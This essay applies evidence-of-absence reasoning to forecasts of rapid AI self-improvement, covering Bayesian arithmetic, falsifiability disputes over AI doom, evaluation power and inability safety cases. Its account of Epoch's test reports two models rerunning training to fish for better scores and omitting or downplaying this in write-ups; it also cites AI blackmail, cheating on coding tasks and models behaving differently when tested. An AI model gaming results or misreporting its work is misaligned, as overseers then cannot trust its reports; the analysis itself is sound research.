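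Usually nobody can be certain that a sign would have appeared, so probabilities are more useful than Walton's premise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives rapid self-improvement a 30% chance of beginning within ten years. She decides to look for an early sign, such as an AI system that invents a better training method than its developers have, without their help. She thinks the sign would have a 40% chance of having appeared by today if rapid self-improvement is coming in that period, and a 5% chance if it is not. She looks carefully and does not find it.

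The chance of finding no sign was 60% if the process is coming and 95% if it is not, a likelihood ratio of about 0.63. Finding no sign therefore lowers her probability from 30% to about 21%. Out of 1,000 cases like hers, the process is coming in 300, and 180 of those show no sign yet. It is not coming in the other 700, and 665 of those show no sign. The process is therefore coming in 180 of the 845 cases without a sign, or about 21%.

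Now suppose that the sign had a 95% chance of appearing if the process were coming. Only 15 of the 300 cases would then show no sign, so the process would be coming in 15 of the 680 cases without a sign, and her probability would fall to about 2%. If the sign had a 5% chance of appearing either way, the process would be coming in 285 of the 950 cases without a sign, and her probability would stay at 30%.

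The three results could also come from one sign and three deadlines, as with the building site. A sign that is almost certain to appear one year before a capability arrives may be only likely ten years before, and fifty years before it may be no more likely than if the capability weren't coming. The sign's absence can therefore count strongly against a forecast for next year but leave a forecast for the middle of the century unchanged.

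Several missing signs are stronger evidence than one, which is why Bell had a stronger case than Howorth. If the forecaster looks for four independent signs, each with the 40% and 5% chances, and finds none, her probability falls from 30% to about 6%. If one company's secrecy would hide all four, however, the signs aren't independent, and looking for the other three adds little.

Even a steep fall in her probability may not change what she should do. Suppose she thinks that rapid self-improvement, if it begins, has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The missing sign then lowers her probability of disaster from 3% to about 2.1% if the sign had a 40% chance of appearing, and to about 0.22% if it had a 95% chance. Both are still above 0.2%, the probability at which the cheaper precaution in the earlier example breaks even.

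### Gaps in the fossil record

The philosopher Elliott Sober accepts that the slogan is literally false but thinks it is often nearly true. Many searches were unlikely to find anything even if the claim was correct, so their failure makes very little difference. Brewer quotes his explanation that when something makes a small difference, "it often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference".

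Sober's main example is the fossil record. Biologists who want to know whether two species share an ancestor might send an expedition to look for a fossil intermediate between them. Few animals become fossils, and expeditions find few of the fossils that exist. Suppose the chance of finding an intermediate is 1% if the species share an ancestor and 0.1% if they do not. Finding one would multiply the odds of a shared ancestor by ten. Finding none would multiply them by about 0.99, lowering a probability of 50% to 49.8%. A creationist who points to a gap in the fossil record therefore has only very weak evidence.

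People can also misjudge the strength of such evidence. Brewer cites the coelacanth, a fish that scientists believed had died out in the Cretaceous period because they had found no later fossils. In 1938 somebody caught a live one off the coast of South Africa.

Strevens suggests another reading of the slogan, in which absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence, meaning that scientists cannot agree on how much it counts. If an expedition finds the intermediate fossil, everyone can agree that the animal existed, because an animal that never existed leaves no fossils. If it finds nothing, they can also agree that this counts slightly against the animal's existence. But to say how much, they would need to know how likely such an animal was to leave a fossil where the expedition dug. That depends on where the animal lived, how it behaved and what ate it, which scientists can only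 guess for an animal they have never seen. So they have no agreed way to decide whether the animal probably never existed or they have not searched enough.

Strevens offers this as an interpretation of the slogan without defending it. He admits that it leads to the extreme doctrine that no amount of fruitless searching is scientific evidence that something does not exist, unless people have searched everywhere it could be. Still, he describes the trouble with arguments about AI well. A sceptic and a worrier may agree that a missing sign counts against rapid self-improvement, but the sceptic may think the sign had a 95% chance of appearing if rapid self-improvement were coming, and the worrier only 40%. If both started out thinking rapid self-improvement was 30% likely, the sceptic ends at 2% and the worrier at 21%. They would do better to argue about how likely the sign was to appear than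 about who has the burden of proof. Their disagreement is no reason to ignore the missing sign, since even the worrier should now be below 30%.

Brewer thinks the probability-based approach leaves something out. Geologists disagree by billions of years about when plate tectonics, the movement of large pieces of the Earth's crust, began. Some kinds of rock seem to form only when one plate slides under another, and are almost entirely missing from the geological record before about a billion years ago. Even if older ones formed, so much can happen to a rock in that time that nobody should be very confident of finding them. Still, the geologist Robert Stern treats their absence as evidence that the present episode of plate tectonics began late.

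His opponents have to explain where the rocks went, and some of their explanations can be tested, such as the claim that erosion removed them. Stern answers that erosion affects each kind of rock differently, so if it had removed most of them, the amounts of the different kinds would not rise and fall together over time as they do. Brewer concludes that geologists are right to treat the missing rocks as evidence, because doing so leads them to test assumptions they might not otherwise test.

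This is a good reason to investigate a hypothesis, but it does not make the hypothesis more probable. The same approach could help with AI. If someone claims that rapid self-improvement is under way in secret, the secrecy would explain the lack of public evidence, but others can ask what else would be true if the claim were right. A company with such a process would probably release better products than people would expect from its spending and staff, and its rivals would have strong reasons to hire its researchers and find out why.

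### Whether the news would have reached us

Most people rely on researchers and journalists to look for signs of new AI capabilities, and reason that if something important had happened, they would have heard. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied this reasoning under the name "coverage". Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, describes the idea as the assurance that "if p were true, I would have heard about it by now", where p can be any claim. This reasoning requires informants who would quickly discover and report the fact, and whose reports would reach the person relying on them.

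Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list Goldberg's five conditions by name. Applied to news about AI, they come to roughly this:

- **Source existence:** somebody is in a position to find out.
- **Reliable coverage:** that source would find out and report it.
- **Sufficient interval:** enough time has passed for the report to come out.
- **Silence:** no report has reached me.
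- **Receptivity:** I would have noticed a report if there had been one.

People tend to notice that they haven't heard about something without checking whether they would have. In an essay for the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes a friend who denied that extreme poverty in the world had fallen greatly over two decades, reasoning that he would have heard. It had fallen, but the decline had received little news coverage. By contrast, everyone would know if the Eiffel Tower had collapsed. Levy adds that coverage is poor for small details and obscure subjects. Most of us would never hear that scientists had revised their date for a Bronze Age volcanic eruption.

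How strongly a lack of news counts against rapid self-improvement depends on how far the process would have got. If AI systems had already made research many times faster and many new products were appearing, the news would be hard to miss. But the public might hear nothing for months if one company had just noticed that its systems were getting better at improving their successors, because the company would be the only source and might prefer to keep quiet.

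Secrecy can make silence about an otherwise strong sign much less informative. The sign in the example has a 95% chance of appearing if the process is coming and a 5% chance if it is not. If the public would hear about it only half the time, the chance of hearing nothing is 52.5% if the process is coming and 97.5% if it is not. Hearing nothing then lowers the forecaster's probability from 30% to about 19%, instead of to 2%. A rule requiring companies to report such signs would therefore make later silence more informative.

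### Hypotheses that predict no early signs

In the cases so far, an early sign was at least somewhat more likely if the hypothesis was true. A hypothesis is harder to assess if it implies that everything will look normal until the capability arrives. Critics often call such hypotheses unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against them.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, make this charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that if developers keep using anything like today's training methods, they will produce AI systems with goals very different from ours, and that once these systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals. Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be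 unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. But they say that if the theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

Barnett and colleagues also think that the evidence from earlier systems counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations not covered in training, and rarely catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour reveals little about an AI system's motives, because developers trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues object that one could say the same about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but a poisoning plot is implausible without specific evidence of one.

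A coworker who brings cookies is unlikely to be a poisoner, but the cookies are only weak evidence of that, because a generous coworker and a careful poisoner would both bring them. People eat the cookies because their prior probability of poisoning is low, since they know from long experience that hardly any coworkers are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that could overpower humanity, so the example does not show how suspicious to be of those systems.

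The two complaints are also hard to reconcile. The lack of plotting by today's systems is evidence against the theory only if the theory implies that they would be plotting, and in that case the theory is falsifiable. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the theory did make a prediction about today's systems and that its supporters explained the failure away afterwards. They do accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of claiming, each time new evidence came in, that their views had been compatible with it all along. If Yudkowsky and Soares did this, the fault is in how they defend the theory, and readers can check by looking at what they wrote before the evidence arrived.

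In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a forum reader, S.K., gives a reason to expect today's systems to behave well even if the theory is right. No current model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. Good behaviour now is therefore fairly likely whether or not the theory is right, which makes it weak evidence either way. It is still some evidence, because a hostile system that was not very clever might try anyway and get caught.

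Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, argue that a real danger might be very hard to observe in advance. They consider the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if pursued to the extreme, and take no position on whether it is true. Nobody should test it directly unless they are already confident it is false. Indirect tests usually involve building powerful AI, which adds to the danger if there is one.

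Researchers could study a theoretical model instead, but a useful model has to include whatever the argument depends on. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of Bob, who argues that a rocket pointed straight at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. Nobody can check his argument with a model in which the Moon stands still. A model of extinction by AI would need surroundings that the AI system can take apart for resources, an outcome that represents human extinction, and realistic ways for the system to get around restrictions. A model that just gave the system one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" would be too simple. Experts would also have to work out the system's best strategy, which gets harder with every added feature. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction by AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

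They present this as a possibility and do not prove it. They think researchers may be able to divide the problem into parts and study each with a simpler model. Their hypothesis also assumes unlimited power to pursue a goal, which real systems may never have. Unless it happens very suddenly or in secret, rapid self-improvement should be easier to observe than extinction, since it consists of research that people can measure as it happens. But where the argument holds, it answers the charge of unfalsifiability. If people could not have found evidence of a danger even if it were real, their failure to find any does not make the danger less probable.

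### The price of predicting silence

Missing evidence does not make a future capability more probable. Yudkowsky explained why in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), eighteen years before the Mechanize essay. Yudkowsky's essay begins with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches try to seem virtuous. They treated both fear in prison and a lack of fear the same way.

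Probability theory rules this out. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E,

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given no E) × P(no E)

The probability someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence must equal the average of the probabilities they might give it afterward, weighted by how likely each result is. So if learning that a woman has lived a good life raises the probability that she is a witch, learning that she has lived a wicked life must lower it.

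The forecaster's numbers are consistent with the rule. The sign that has a 40% chance of appearing if the process is coming appears in 155 of her 1,000 cases. The process is coming in 120 of those 155 cases, or 77%, and in 21% of the other 845. Weighting 77% by 0.155 and 21% by 0.845 gives about 30%, her starting estimate, because the small chance of a large rise offsets the large chance of a small fall.

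A hypothesis gains no support from a lack of warning signs merely because it is compatible with that lack. People who think a sudden leap in AI capability would come without warning and people who expect no leap at all both expect to see no warning signs, so their absence does not support one view over the other. Anyone who claims that the absence makes a leap more likely has to accept that warning signs would make it less likely.

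The rule also applies to the dispute over the book. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases in which AI systems resorted to blackmail or cheated on coding tasks. They say these cases look just like what their theory predicts and unlike what one would expect if it were easy to make AI systems nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is distinctly human, and so supports the opposite conclusion. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that such cases support their theory, they must also become less confident in it if later systems stop behaving this way, which makes the theory more falsifiable than its critics think.

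In practice, a hypothesis can avoid losing probability when expected evidence is missing if its supporters quietly change it. "Rapid self-improvement within ten years" covers a gradual version, with early signs, and a sudden version, without them. Suppose the forecaster's 30% consists of 20% for the gradual version and 10% for the sudden one. The chance that the sign would have appeared by now is 95% if the gradual version is true, and 5% if either the sudden version is true or rapid self-improvement won't happen within ten years.

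| | Before looking | If the sign is missing | If the sign appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual version | 20% | 1.3% | 82.6% |
| Sudden version | 10% | 12.3% | 2.2% |
| Not within ten years | 70% | 86.4% | 15.2% |

If the sign is missing, the combined probability of the two versions falls from 30% to about 14%. The sudden version becomes a little more probable, but only because the gradual one is now very unlikely. It is still one-seventh as probable as "not within ten years", as it was before she looked. If she says "then it will be sudden" and stays at 30%, she has moved the gradual version's share to the sudden version without any evidence for it. A sceptic who treats the missing sign as refuting both versions makes the opposite mistake.

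Giving the sudden version more than 12% requires other reasons that belong in the prior, such as an argument about how AI research works or about how often similar leaps have happened in other fields.

The sudden version should influence policy more than its probability alone suggests, because it would probably come without warning. A government might plan to act only when the sign appears. Under the forecaster's original numbers, rapid self-improvement begins within ten years in 300 of 1,000 cases. By now the government has had its warning in 195 of those 300, including only five of the 100 sudden cases.

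## What failed tests of AI systems show

People can test for the forecaster's early sign, an AI system that invents a better training method than its developers have. The research group Epoch AI ran such a test in 2026, and the models failed. On the forecaster's numbers, that result should lower her probability of rapid self-improvement within ten years from 30% to about 21%. But her calculation is based on the assumption that a model with the ability would have passed. Tests often fail to detect what they are designed to detect, and statisticians have ways of measuring how often.

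### Power, intervals and the rule of three

By convention, researchers call a difference significant when chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a short note for doctors, Altman and Bland (1995) observe that people confuse significant results with important ones, but that misreading non-significant results is "a far greater problem". A reader who sees "no significant difference" and concludes that there is no difference has made an argument from ignorance.

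A test's statistical power is the probability that it will give a significant result if there is a real effect of a stated size. A trial with 90% power to detect a doubling will miss a real doubling one time in ten. If there is no effect, the trial will come out null about 95% of the time. For a null result, then,

likelihood ratio = (1 − power) / 0.95

At 90% power, this ratio is about 0.11, so someone who first thought a doubling and no effect equally likely would lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 10%. At 36% power, the ratio is about 0.67, and the same person would lower it only to about 40%.

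A confidence interval shows which effect sizes are still plausible after a null result. Researchers calculate a 95% interval by a method that captures the true effect size in 95% of repeated studies. An interval that includes "no effect" may also include effects large enough to worry about, so both ends matter.

Some tests end with a count of zero. Suppose a tester asks a model to do something n times, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

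(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

A model that fails a test 100 times out of 100 may still succeed up to 3% of the time, which would mean up to 30,000 successes in a million uses. A tester would need to see 30,000 failures in a row to lower that upper limit to one in 10,000.

Dividing three by the number of failed attempts gives a misleading upper bound on the success rate when the attempts are not independent. A hundred attempts with the same bad instructions provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one attempt than of a hundred independent ones. When the AI company Prime Intellect set several models to work on an AI research task without internet access, none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The calculation would be misleading here too, because the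 runs came from different models, and runs by the same model share that model's tendencies.

### A trial with 153 novices

By 2025, language models were beating experts on some written biology tests, which raised the worry that they could help beginners do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that companies normally add. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completion of a core set of three tasks, and the assessors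 did not know who had used AI.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core set, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that AI help tripled the completion rate, but it does not rule out a doubling or a fall of three-quarters.

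When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The AI group's rate is about 2.1 times the internet group's in the first pair and 2.3 times in the second. Both ratios are inside the interval, so the trial did not exclude the relative effect that its designers were looking for. It did exclude the absolute effect, because four successes in 77 give an upper limit of about 13% for the AI group, far below 27% or 40%. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not help a large share of beginners complete this work in eight weeks, but it provides hardly any evidence that they did not double a small number.

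The trial was this weak because the work was much harder for beginners than the planners had expected. Under their assumptions, the planned sample would have given about 90% power. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the power was only about 36% to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% to detect a tripling.

The other measurements point towards a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. On one of those tasks, the rate was 68.8% in the AI group and 55.3% in the other group. That difference was just short of statistical significance, but became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session. One significant result among several tasks and two ways of counting people is weaker evidence than the same result from a single test. The share of people who reached each intermediate step was also higher in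 the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that model after seeing how few people had finished, so its estimate deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered.

The participants may also have got less out of the models than other people would. They had four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But on the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more did no better, which counts against the explanation that participants simply used them too little. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

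For a government choosing safeguards, the upper end of the interval matters more than the 0.79. If a doubling would do enough harm to justify a safeguard, the trial is only a weak reason to go without it.

### Two tests of AI research

Tests of what models can do on their own are more relevant to rapid self-improvement than the trial, which measured what people could do with a model's help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval. Epoch gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on the graphics processors (GPUs) that developers use to train AI. It asked them to invent a post-training technique, a way to train a language model further after it has learned from a large body of text, that beat a strong existing one. Epoch judged the results against a method from a recent paper by human researchers,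 in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or could go online.

Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its technique slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Even that smaller gain seemed to come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

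Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would produce a higher score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Someone who read only the write-ups might have mistaken two failures for successes.

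Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, that had probably been trained on the paper containing the answer. It gave Fable 5 another try with the paper's text. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the human method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. None of the three matched the original score. Owen and Bye infer that models have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

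That inference makes the test weaker evidence about whether models can invent. If a model can fall short after reading the recipe, it might also fall short after devising an equally good one. The result is better evidence that these models could not yet do the whole job alone, which rapid self-improvement without human researchers would require. But the test covered only one task and compared the models with a published success, which many human teams given the same 3,000 hours would presumably also have failed to match.

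Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the models more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers, so that the findings could not be looked up, and gave it to an agent, a model that plans and acts over many steps. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, GPU time and access to the open internet. One author from each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a top conference.

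The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty rented hardware. This surprised the project's collaborators more than the rejections did. Before seeing any results, their median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%, and 9 of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

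The research failed partly because the agents misread their own null results. One agent had to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. It tried six approaches, mostly on data it had artificially altered, and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had more than four days left and finished with over half of its model budget unspent.

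Two failures in two attempts are very weak evidence on their own. The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for so few attempts, but solving (1 − p)^2 = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of 78% on the success rate. The reviews and the agents' logs are better evidence. Neither paper came close to succeeding, both had the same faults, and most of those faults recurred when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. They disclose two reasons for caution: the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the project's leaders are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is not imminent. They released the reviews and most of the raw material so that others can check their work.

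### What a low score leaves open

A failed test shows only that an AI system did not do the task that time, with those instructions, tools and budget, whereas a genuine success proves that it can. The best score anyone has obtained is therefore a minimum estimate of what the model can do, and someone else may get a higher score from it.

An AI system's test score can depend heavily on the software used to run it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that people can solve without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning effort when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. At the same effort, it scored 98.6% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning between requests, and the run cost about a third less. A tester who had used only the first setup would have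 reported that Astra failed more than a third of the test.

Kirgis and colleagues saw a smaller effect of this kind. In trial runs without extended reasoning, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers, so the team increased the reasoning for the main experiment. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. Two-thirds of their collaborators thought the software around the model might explain a failure. The repeat with different software makes that explanation less likely, though the team spent less time tuning the second software.

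Testers can never try every setup, but they can make a failure more informative by trying the ones most likely to work. For example, Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper, which ruled out lack of access to it as an explanation for a failure. If a model still fails after skilled people have given it good tools, plenty of money and strong hints, that failure has a lower likelihood ratio than a failure on the first attempt.

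### How quickly a null result can expire

Even a thorough test covers only the models that existed at the time. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows how quickly results can become outdated. Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians because earlier tests had become too easy for models. According to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, leading models solved under 2% of the original problems in November 2024. Epoch later added a harder level, Tier 4, with 50 problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers based on weeks of their own research. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

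In September 2026, fourteen months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It also solved the one problem that no model had solved before.

The two scores come from slightly different tests. OpenAI had noticed errors in the problems, and after an audit in 2026 Epoch corrected twelve of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. Errors like these can make models look weaker than they are, since a correct solution gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. But they cannot explain the rise. At launch, all the models together had solved only three problems. Even if they had also solved all twelve corrected problems, their combined score would have been 15 of 43, or about 35%.

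The 5% score was accurate for the models of July 2025, but treating it as a forecast would have been a mistake. Benchmark designers usually choose problems that current models cannot solve, so a low score at launch partly reflects that choice and is little guide to how soon models will score high. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a similar change with the strategy video game Slay the Spire. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

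These two cases are memorable because the change was so fast, but other weaknesses have lasted longer. Kirgis and colleagues pointed out in August 2026 that models had still not mastered SimpleBench, a set of multiple-choice trick questions, despite mastering much more technical tests. A forecaster would need to know how long failures typically last, including the less memorable ones, before using any single example to predict when models will pass Epoch's research test.

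Rerunning that test on new models is also difficult. Astra and Fable 5.1 probably already knew the paper, so their scores could not show whether they would have invented its method. Epoch plans to repeat the exercise, but it needs an unseen innovation for each generation of models.

### High scores on narrower tests

People who worry about AI can make the reverse mistake of treating a high score as proof of a broader ability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on the revised Tier 4 and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, but the same two models failed to invent a useful training method. Evidently, a model that can solve hard mathematics problems with definite answers may still fail at choosing experiments, running them and judging noisy results.

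A model can also reach a right answer in a way the test's author did not intend, and the score alone would not show this. The mathematician Jay Pantone wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved. According to henry, Pantone said that earlier models had always looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a harder test, a benchmark of 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, in a form that a computer can check. Astra solved two. This score is again only a minimum for what Astra can do. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and a larger budget might let it solve more of the 68.

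Models also do worse on everyday work than benchmarks suggest. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two models averaged 65%. The researchers offer several reasons for the gap. Benchmarks tend to include only work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test.

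The trial with novices is another example. The models had beaten experts on written questions, but they made no significant difference to how many novices finished the work.

### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One common form is the inability argument, in which a developer claims that a system is safe because it could not cause the harm in question even if it or a user tried. AI companies' own safety rules often rely on such arguments. They are attractive because they do not depend on the system's motives or on anyone's good behaviour. But they treat a test's failure to find a dangerous ability as a reason to go ahead, which requires stronger evidence of inability than most tests provide.

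Failing a test is evidence that an AI system cannot cause a harm only if the test covers something the harm requires. Suppose a developer argued that its agents could not set off rapid self-improvement because agents failed the test by Kirgis and colleagues. The argument would work only if rapid self-improvement needs the kind of open-ended research they tested. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of advanced AI development needs such research. Some of it involves improving a measurable score step by step, and agents have already beaten human experts at several tasks like that. An inability argument is stronger when a model fails at something much easier than the harm and plainly necessary for it. For example, a system that cannot write a working program will not take over a company's programming.

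The testers also have to get about as much out of the system as anyone will in real use. As the two ARC-AGI-3 scores show, a user with better software than the tester may find an ability that the tester reported as missing. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), outsiders can train it further, which a tester who only typed in instructions has not tried. A model that can detect a test may also behave differently during it, which weakens the evidence from its failures.

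The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model would succeed at a harmful task once in every 1,000 attempts on average. A tester who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes. A criminal who can make 1,000 attempts and recognise a success has about a 63% chance of getting at least one. The tester's 100 failures would be evidence that the model rarely succeeds, but they wouldn't show that it can't.

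Even a sound inability argument holds only until somebody improves the model or the tools around it, so developers need to repeat the tests and governments need to allow for the time that precautions take. Suppose Tier 4 had measured a dangerous ability, and a precaution against it took two years to prepare. A government that started work on the day of the launch, when the best score was 5%, would have finished about ten months after Astra scored 97.6%, rather than the two years after if it had waited for that score before starting.

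## What a missing proof of impossibility shows

The planning argument relies on nobody having shown that rapid self-improvement is impossible. How strongly the lack of a proof supports the argument depends on what kind of impossibility is meant and how likely it is that someone would have proved it by now.

### Five kinds of impossibility

People call a thing impossible for very different reasons.

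| Impossible | Example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| By logic | A program that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish | A mathematical proof |
| By physical law | A message that travels faster than light | A well-tested law, and a derivation showing that the thing would break it |
| By computational cost | A fast method that always finds the shortest tour of any list of cities | A proof that the work grows too quickly with the size of the problem, usually from an unproven assumption |
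| With known engineering | A power station that runs on nuclear fusion | Evidence about the designs and materials that exist |
| At an affordable price | Gold made from other metals in a particle accelerator, for sale | An estimate of the cost |

A mathematical proof holds forever, and a derivation from physical law holds as long as the law does, which is why physicists have been able to rule out a few disasters in advance. But claims about engineering and price are engineers' estimates for a particular time, not proofs, and they go out of date.

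No law of logic or physics obviously rules out rapid self-improvement, since people do AI research and AI systems already do some of it. Most doubts about it are about engineering and cost. Sceptics wonder whether each improvement will make the next one harder to find, or whether the experiments will be too expensive. Such doubts would not lead to an impossibility proof even if they were correct, so the lack of a proof is almost no evidence about whether they are.

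### Deutsch's principle

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that only the laws of nature set permanent limits on what people can achieve. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay on his ideas, quotes him as saying that anything those laws do not forbid is "achievable, given the right knowledge". He reasons that if something stayed out of reach whatever people knew, that would be a regularity in nature, and some law would have to explain it. Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* gives the example of a simple fusion reactor, which is beyond present technology although physicists are confident that no law forbids it.

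The essay raises the worry that this claim is a tautology, since people can solve any problem if they know how. The claim has some content, because it implies that nothing nature permits is beyond all possible knowledge. But the phrase "given the right knowledge" leaves open everything a planner would want to know, including how long the knowledge will take to find and whether anyone will find it.

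Deutsch kept these questions apart when he wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he says that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, but that AGI must be possible because a computer program can in principle imitate any physical object in as much detail as anyone likes, and a brain is a physical object. The forum post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes him as saying that the people who called AGI impossible and the people who called it imminent were both mistaken.

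Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who believe that AGI will never exist, reply in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that Deutsch's principle about imitating physical objects is a conjecture, not a theorem. They add that simulating a brain would require the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This is a good answer to anyone who treats Deutsch's principle as a forecast. It doesn't show that physics forbids AGI, and Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, don't say that it does.

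The planning argument also starts from a weaker premise than Deutsch's, because it assumes only that nobody has found a law forbidding something, not that no such law exists. In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would stop examining perpetual-motion machines and solutions to three ancient geometrical problems: squaring the circle, trisecting the angle and doubling the cube. Nobody had yet proved any of the four impossible. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that the angle could not be trisected or the cube doubled, physicists worked out the conservation of energy in the 1840s, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that the circle could not be squared. For more than sixty years, an inventor could have truthfully told the Academy that nobody had shown his project to be impossible. The Academy did not need such a proof to decide how its members should spend their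 time.

### How much a missing proof weighs

Suppose someone gives a technology a 10% chance of being possible. Out of 1,000 technologies like it, 100 are possible and 900 are not. If researchers would by now have proved 90 of the 900 impossible, the other 810 still lack a proof, as do the 100 possible ones, since no sound proof against them can exist. Of the 910 technologies without a proof, 100 are possible, so the lack of a proof raises this technology's probability of being possible from 10% to about 11%.

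If researchers would have found proofs for nine in ten, only 90 of the impossible technologies would still lack one. The probability would then rise to 100 out of 190, or about 53%. In general, if d is the chance that a proof would have appeared by now given that the thing is impossible,

new odds = prior odds / (1 − d)

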